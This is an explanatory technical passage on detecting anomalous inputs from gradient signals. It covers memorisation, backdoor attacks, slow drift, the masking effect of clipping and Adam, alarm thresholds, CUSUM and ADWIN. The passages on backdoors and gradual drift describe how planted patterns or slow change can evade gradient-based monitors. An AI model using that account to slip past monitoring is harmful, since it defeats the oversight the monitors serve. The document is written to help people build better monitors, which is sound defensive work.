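Yang and colleagues tested no gradient-based detectors. GradNorm would probably have the same problem, because it uses only the features and probabilities of the last layer. Gradients from earlier layers might not. Suppose a network receives two numbers, shape and tint, and its first layer gives tint a weight of zero. The inputs (3, 1) and (3, 50) then produce the same output and the same last-layer gradient. But the gradient entry for the tint weight is the error passed back times the tint, so it is 50 times as large for the second input. This difference reveals the unusual tint as long as the error passed back is not zero, though checking the tint directly would also reveal it.

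Yang and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't use gradients. It measures how far an image lies from the training images in the original DINOv2's features and rejects the image if the distance is too great. A detector on the narrowly trained network then checks the remaining images. With KNN as that detector, the FPR95 fell from 25.4% to 3.2% for different domains but rose slightly, from 61.9% to 65.2%, for new classes.

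### Patterns the model has already fitted

Rare inputs can also have small gradients because the model saw something like them in training. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured the *memorisation* of an example as the chance that a network classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the chance when the example is left out of the training data. If the chances are 95% and 20%, the score is 0.75.

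The estimated scores for ImageNet come from 2,000 networks, each trained on a random 70% of the data. About 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. The high-scoring images were a mixture of atypical images, outliers and mislabelled examples. The research on data selection found that such examples tend to have the largest gradients early in training. Once the network has memorised them, their loss is low and their gradients are usually small.

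Memorising one image can also affect the network's response to new ones. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 ImageNet test images, about 3% of the test set, whose correct classification depended noticeably on particular memorised training images. For 1,298 of them, it depended on just one. A network may therefore classify a rare kind of image correctly after training on only one similar example. Feldman and Zhang measured accuracy, not gradients, but the gradient is small when a network's answer is correct and confident.

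Language models also memorise text, and *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger models generally do so faster. A model that has learned the standard wording of a fraudulent email can easily predict the next such email. That email will therefore produce a small gradient, however harmful its purpose, because the gradient measures how badly the model predicts the text.

Someone who tampers with the training data can make a pattern familiar on purpose. In a *backdoor attack*, the attacker adds a pattern to some training images so that the trained classifier gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), a study of defenses, compared nine kinds of attack on CIFAR-10. In every case the average loss fell faster on the altered images than on the clean ones, and for six kinds it was almost zero after two passes through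 the data.

Their defence therefore looks for unusually low losses early in training, whereas anomaly detection usually looks for high ones. A low loss is also an unreliable sign, because some altered images kept a high loss and many clean ones reached a low loss later. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) similarly assumes that planted patterns are simple enough for a very small classifier to learn. After training, an image with the pattern may be rare in use and dangerous to act on, yet produce only a very small gradient.

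### Slow drift and repetition

A large change can also go undetected if it is gradual, because an online learner adapts along the way. Suppose a learner has one weight, an input that is always 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Its weight starts at 2, which matches the target. In one run, the target jumps to 12 and stays there. In the other, it rises by 0.02 at every observation and reaches 12 after 500 observations. At observation 501, the target returns to 2 in both runs.

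| Observation | Target after a jump | Update size | Target during a drift | Update size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.00 | 2.02 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.39 | 2.20 | 0.013 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.05 | 2.60 | 0.019 |
| 500 | 12 | 0.00 | 12.00 | 0.020 |
| 501 | 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.98 |

The total change is the same, but the largest update on the way up is fifty times smaller during the drift. If the targets also varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1, ordinary updates would be about 0.1 in size and would hide the drift.

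A different learning rate would not make the drift easier to see in the updates. Once the learner is steadily following the target, it moves by 0.02 per observation at any workable rate, because the target moves that fast. The error does depend on the rate, and settles at 0.2 here but would approach 2 with a learning rate of 0.01. A frozen copy of the original learner would be wrong by 10 at the end of the drift, so the data still contain evidence of the drift even though the updates don't show it.

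Detectors that monitor errors have related difficulties. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) notes that a standard method that tracks a model's error rate can have trouble detecting very slow drift. A later version tracks the distance between successive errors and is more sensitive to gradual change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that a new pattern must stay stable for some time before a detector can distinguish it from noise. During that time, a learner that keeps adapting fits the new pattern, which reduces the errors the detector relies on.

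*The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that update as data arrives. After a change in the data, small updates within the existing trees absorbed 98.6% of the temporary rise in error. Accuracy could recover before detectors that add up errors over time had counted enough of them to raise an alarm. Decision trees don't learn by gradients, but the one-weight learner has the same problem because its updates are proportional to its errors.

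Gradients also shrink when a new value repeats after a sudden change. In the first run, the jump to 12 is obvious at observation 1, but by observation 30 the update is only a twentieth as large, although the target is still far from its old value. Behrouz and colleagues cite this tendency as a reason for adding momentum to Titans. If the memory used only the current gradient, that gradient could become extremely small after several surprising steps, and the memory might miss what comes next. A monitor that starts late or checks only a sample of inputs could miss the short period when the anomaly still produces large updates.

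By then the learner has adapted to the anomaly, so the return to the original, harmless value at observation 501 produces the large update. If a faulty sensor caused the jump, the monitor would raise an alarm when somebody repaired the sensor.

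## From a measured update to an alarm

Several steps can keep the gradient of one unusual input from triggering an alarm. Training software averages it with other gradients, an optimiser rescales it, and an engineer has to choose a threshold that separates it from ordinary variation.

### One input in a batch

Suppose a batch holds 256 inputs whose gradients all have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, at right angles to each other. Their squared lengths then add up, so the sum has length $\sqrt{256} = 16$ and the average has length 16/256 = 0.0625. If one gradient is ten times as long, the average becomes

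$$\frac{\sqrt{255 + 10^2}}{256} = \frac{18.84}{256} = 0.0736$$

which is only 18% more. If all the gradients pointed the same way, the increase would be 3.5%. Real gradients fall between these cases. Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, describe a batch gradient as a common part plus noise that shrinks as the batch grows, so very large batches are closer to the second case.

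An 18% rise would go unnoticed in practice. In *CAST*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a 19-billion-parameter language model ten times, each time handling large gradients differently. With ordinary clipping, the median gradient norm of a batch after warm-up was 0.154, and one batch in a hundred exceeded 0.457. They counted a spike when the norm was more than twice the median of the previous 100 steps. Each batch held 2,048 sequences, so a single sequence would need a gradient about 78 times the usual length to cause a spike, even if the sequences' gradients all pointed in unrelated directions.

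### Gradients for single inputs

A monitor therefore needs per-example gradients, which ordinary training doesn't produce. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) explains that the software stacks the inputs together and computes each layer's average gradient with one large matrix multiplication. Processing the inputs one at a time would give separate gradients but waste most of the hardware's capacity for parallel work.

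The cheapest alternative uses only the last layer, where the product formula gives the norm without a backward pass.

For earlier layers, Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, showed how to get every input's norm without building its gradient. In a fully connected layer, each gradient entry is an incoming number $a_i$ times an error $d_j$, so the squared norm splits into two factors:

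$$\|\nabla_W L\|_2^2 = \sum_{i,j} a_i^2\, d_j^2 = \|a\|_2^2 \cdot \|d\|_2^2$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes 8,192 numbers per example instead of 16.8 million. An ordinary backward pass already computes those 8,192 numbers.

Text is harder because a language model applies the same weights to every token. The tokens' gradients add up before anyone can take the norm, and they may partly cancel. The calculation has to compare every pair of tokens $t$ and $s$:

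$$\|\nabla_W L\|_2^2 = \sum_{t,s} (a_t \cdot a_s)(d_t \cdot d_s)$$

The shortcut's computation grows with the square of the text's length. By a rule that Gray and colleagues cite, in a layer of this size it moves less data than building the full gradient only for texts of up to about 2,900 tokens. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) limits memory use by processing the network one layer at a time.

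For longer texts, the software can build each gradient, square its entries and discard it. *ZEMA* (2026) describes GPU code that does this without writing a whole per-example gradient to memory. The code took 181 milliseconds per training step but replaced 148 milliseconds of ordinary work, so it added about 33 milliseconds. It sums the squares over all inputs, so a monitor would need a version that keeps a separate total for each input.

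Gray and colleagues found that per-example gradient norms take even less computation to measure in the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing between other layers and have few parameters. Measuring the norms there did not slow training. In a model with 111 million parameters, the ratio of noise to common signal in these layers closely followed the ratio for the whole network. But this ratio describes a whole batch, and they did not test whether an unusual input that stands out in the full gradient also stands out in the normalisation layers.

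A monitor that uses the gradient's direction needs more than the norm. *Random projection* compresses the gradient by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, which roughly preserves lengths and angles. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, reduce $a$ and $d$ to 64 numbers each, so the example layer's gradient shrinks from 16.8 million numbers to 4,096. For a single token, this typically changes the squared length by about 25%, which matters little when detecting a tenfold spike but could hide a small difference. They ran their software, which collects gradients from existing training code, on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four GPUs.

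### Clipping and Adam

Most large training runs clip the gradient before using it. With a limit of 1, for example, norms of 5 and 500 both become 1. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the raw norm once reached 919, about 6,000 times the median, but it would have been recorded as 1 if it had been measured after clipping at that limit.

Other clipping rules can reverse the ranking of inputs by gradient norm. The ZClip method (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many standard deviations $z$ the norm lies above its recent mean. If $z$ exceeds 2.5, ZClip reduces the norm to the mean plus $6.25/z$ standard deviations, so a larger spike ends up with a smaller norm. With a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.04, a raw norm of 0.4 becomes 0.25, and a raw norm of 1.2 becomes 0.21. A norm of 0.29 is below the threshold, so it stays unchanged and is now the largest of the three.

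Adam compresses spikes too, because the spike enters both averages in its update rule. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, recommend $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 1, so that $m = 1$, $v = 1$ and each step equals the learning rate. Then a gradient of 100 arrives:

$$m = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 100 = 10.9, \qquad v = 0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 100^2 = 10.999$$

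$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} = \frac{10.9}{3.317} = 3.29$$

The hundredfold spike makes the step only 3.3 times as large. Many language models, including Li and colleagues', use $\beta_2 = 0.95$ instead, and then the step gets *smaller*:

| Gradient, compared with usual | Step with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | Step with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 0.49 |
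| 1,000 | 3.19 | 0.45 |

The compression is weaker for a parameter whose gradient keeps changing sign. If the gradient is 1 or −1 at random, the usual step is about 0.23 times the learning rate, because the signs mostly cancel in $m$. A hundredfold spike then makes the step about 13 times as large with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, and about twice as large with 0.95. *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (Patitucci and Mokhtari, 2026) gives a bound on the step that holds however large the spike is, and it works out to 7.3 times the learning rate for the recommended settings.

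The spike also distorts later steps. In the steady example with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the next step is 3.0 even though its input is ordinary. Two hundred steps later, $v$ is still about nine times its old value, so ordinary steps are a third of their usual size. In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also found in a simulation that $m$ recovered from a spike after about 50 steps but $v$ had not recovered after 200. A monitor of parameter changes would thus wrongly flag the ordinary input after the spike and then become less sensitive.

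An engineer should log the raw gradient, before clipping and before the optimiser. The raw gradient still depends on the training recipe, because the recipe determines which parameters the model has when the input arrives, so a threshold chosen under one recipe may be useless under another. Li and colleagues' ten runs used the same model, data settings and random seed, yet the number of spikes in the raw gradient norm ranged from 1 to 422.

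### Choosing a threshold

Researchers often avoid the step of turning a measured update into an alarm. Vrba and Mareš, for example, looked for the highest score in a finished run, which a live monitor can't do, and left the choice of an alarm threshold to later work.

A common choice is a moving mean plus a few standard deviations. ZClip updates both after every step, here with $\alpha = 0.97$:

$$\mu_t = \alpha\,\mu_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,g_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \alpha\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 + (1-\alpha)(g_t - \mu_t)^2$$

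where $g_t$ is the gradient norm. If norms followed a normal distribution, about one in 160 would lie more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Kumar and colleagues tested this assumption on two stretches of 135 steps. The early stretch failed, and the later one only just passed (p = 0.051). So few values say almost nothing about events that occur once in 10,000 steps, which are the ones that matter for a monitor with few false alarms.

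A normal distribution can greatly underestimate the largest ordinary values. In Li and colleagues' ordinary clipping run, the maximum over 4,500 steps was 15.2, while a normal distribution with the same median and 99th percentile would have a maximum of about 0.6. It is safer to set the threshold at a high percentile of the values from known ordinary inputs, or to fit a Pareto tail as Extreme Seeking Entropy does. For a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the percentile method needs several times 10,000 ordinary inputs.

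A spike also raises a moving baseline, which makes later spikes harder to detect. If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation 0.1, the alarm threshold is 1.25. After a single norm of 11, the formulas give a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7, which raises the threshold to 5.5. Leaving spikes out of the baseline instead makes the threshold gradually too strict. Kumar and colleagues compromise by updating the baseline with the clipped norm.

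The compromise works for brief spikes but not for lasting changes. If the norm doubles from 1 to 2 and stays there, ZClip reduces each new value almost to the old mean, so the mean never gets much above 1.07 and every later input raises an alarm. An operator may want that if a sensor has failed, but if the change is harmless, someone has to reset the baseline by hand.

### Adding up evidence

Several slightly large gradients in a row can be stronger evidence than one very large one. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, adds up the excess. If $z_t$ is the norm's distance above its usual mean in standard deviations, a typical version is

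$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$, then resets $S_t$ to zero. Subtracting 0.5 at each step keeps ordinary variation from building up. The table compares CUSUM with a test on single norms, assuming independent, normally distributed norms whose mean rises by one standard deviation.

| Test | Average run between false alarms | Average delay after the change |
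|---|---|---|
| One norm above 3 standard deviations | 740 inputs | 44 inputs |
| CUSUM, $h = 5$ | 940 inputs | 10 inputs |
| CUSUM, $h = 8$ | 19,000 inputs | 16 inputs |

Raising $h$ from 5 to 8 makes false alarms twenty times rarer and adds only six inputs to the delay. *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025) describes Lorden's proof that, for a given limit on false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay. The proof requires independent observations. Requests to a deployed model often arrive in runs from the same user, so false alarms would probably be more frequent in practice than in the table.

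*KAISEN* (2026) measured the same trade-off in monitoring medical risk models, using CUSUM on 48 runs that each contained an artificial shift. Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 standard deviations reduced false alarms from 59 to 11, but it also reduced detected shifts from 41 to 38 and raised the average delay from 1.5 to 2.9 data windows. The average covers only detected shifts, so a detector that misses slow cases looks fast. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which runs CUSUM over a language model's tokens to find where made-up content begins, avoids this problem by counting each miss as the longest possible delay. In that paper, accumulating evidence shortened the delay by 3.4 tokens.

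The average time between false alarms may be the wrong target for some operators, because any monitor with a fixed average will eventually raise a false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) contrasts this target with a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which usually means a longer delay in detecting a real change.

Heavy tails are also a problem for CUSUM, because a single norm ten standard deviations above the mean pushes the sum past $h = 5$ immediately. With $z_t$ capped at 3, an alarm would always require at least two inputs. A separate threshold could then detect single extreme inputs, so an operator would know which kind of alarm had occurred.

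*ADWIN*, another widely used test, keeps a window of recent values and compares the average of its older part with that of its newer part. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, it signals a change when the two averages differ by more than

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m} \ln \frac{4|W|}{\delta}}$$

where $|W|$ is the number of values in the window, $\delta$ sets how willing the test is to risk a false alarm, and $m$ depends on the sizes of the two parts. For 1,000 values split in half, $m$ is 250, and with $\delta = 0.002$ the averages must differ by 0.17. The formula assumes values between 0 and 1, such as error rates. A gradient norm has no upper limit, so an engineer would have to cap and rescale it first.

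Like the detectors in the adaptive random forest experiment, ADWIN can miss a change because the learner adapts to it first. In *When to Retrain* (2026), ADWIN triggered about one retraining per run when the model updated on every sample, using 12% of the retraining budget after abrupt changes and 9% after gradual ones. Feeding ADWIN the errors or gradients of a frozen copy would avoid this, but would require running a second model.

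### How many alarms are right

A detector with respectable test results can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Take one that flags 5% of ordinary inputs and 45% of unusual ones, about what GradNorm achieved in its developers' main ImageNet test. If one input in 1,000 is unusual, 100,000 inputs give these numbers:

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 100 | 45 |
| Ordinary | 99,900 | 4,995 |
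| Total | 100,000 | 5,040 |

Only 45 of the 5,040 alarms (0.9%) are correct. If one input in ten were unusual, half of the same detector's alarms would be correct. To match that when one input in 1,000 is unusual, it would have to flag only 0.045% of ordinary inputs, about a hundredth of its current rate, while still catching 45% of the unusual ones. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 shows whether a detector can do this.

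Repeated alarms are stronger evidence than a single alarm if they are independent. Each alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that something is unusual by 45/5 = 9. If the inputs from one source are either all ordinary or all unusual, the probability that they are unusual rises from 0.9% after one alarm to 7.5% after two alarms from two inputs, and to 42% after three from three. In practice, the alarms may not be independent, because a harmless quirk shared by all the inputs from a source could set off all three.

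### When the alarm comes

An alarm can prevent a harmful action only if the score is ready before anyone uses the model's output. Whether the score is ready in time depends on where the target comes from.

| Source of the target | When the score is ready | What the alarm can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An artificial label, or part of the input | Before the output is used | Stop the action |
| The next observation, such as tomorrow's demand | After the output is used | Stop the learning step and warn about later outputs |
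| A human label or complaint | Possibly after many more updates | Prompt a review or a return to an earlier version |

De Vita and colleagues' driving monitor is in the first row because its target is a movement the car has already observed. The score is ready within milliseconds, which leaves time to brake, but the monitor can react only after the vehicle starts behaving oddly. A language model can also be checked early. Each token of a prompt is the target for the tokens before it, so the gradient can be ready before the first word of the reply.

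An electricity forecaster is in the second row because the true demand arrives after the operator has bought the power. The alarm can still stop a faulty reading from changing the model, but only if the software checks the gradient before applying it. Vrba and Mareš's procedure would need a small change, since it updates the filter before calculating the novelty score.

Liu and colleagues show that such a check is practical in a language model. While fine-tuning a billion-parameter model, they scored each example between the backward pass and the optimiser's step, then removed the lower-scoring half of every batch from the gradient. The scores measured agreement with a set of target examples rather than unusual size, but a monitor could intervene at the same point. Removing an example after the optimiser's step is much harder because Adam's averages already include its gradient.

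CUSUM and ADWIN usually raise an alarm only after several unusual inputs, and by then the model may have acted on and learned from all of them. Undoing that learning requires a copy of the parameters and the optimiser's averages saved before the change.

### Cheaper signals

A learner computes its loss anyway, so monitoring it adds almost no computation. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), an online forecaster of demand for cloud computing, detects changes by comparing its errors in two time windows, with a threshold set on validation data. Monitoring a frozen model's features requires stored examples or averages for comparison, but no target or backward pass.

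Computing the gradient of the whole network for every request would roughly triple the computation, because a backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass that produces an answer. It would also take extra memory, because the backward pass uses values from every layer.

An operator can reduce computation by using the loss or the features to choose which inputs get a full gradient. If this first check selects 5% of inputs, and each of those needs another forward pass as well as the backward pass, the extra computation is about 15%. However, the check misses any input that only the gradient would have revealed. De Vita and colleagues' results on the Shifts driving data suggest that such inputs exist, since the loss there did no better than guessing. Computing the gradient for a small random sample of the remaining inputs would give the operator some idea of how many the check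 misses.
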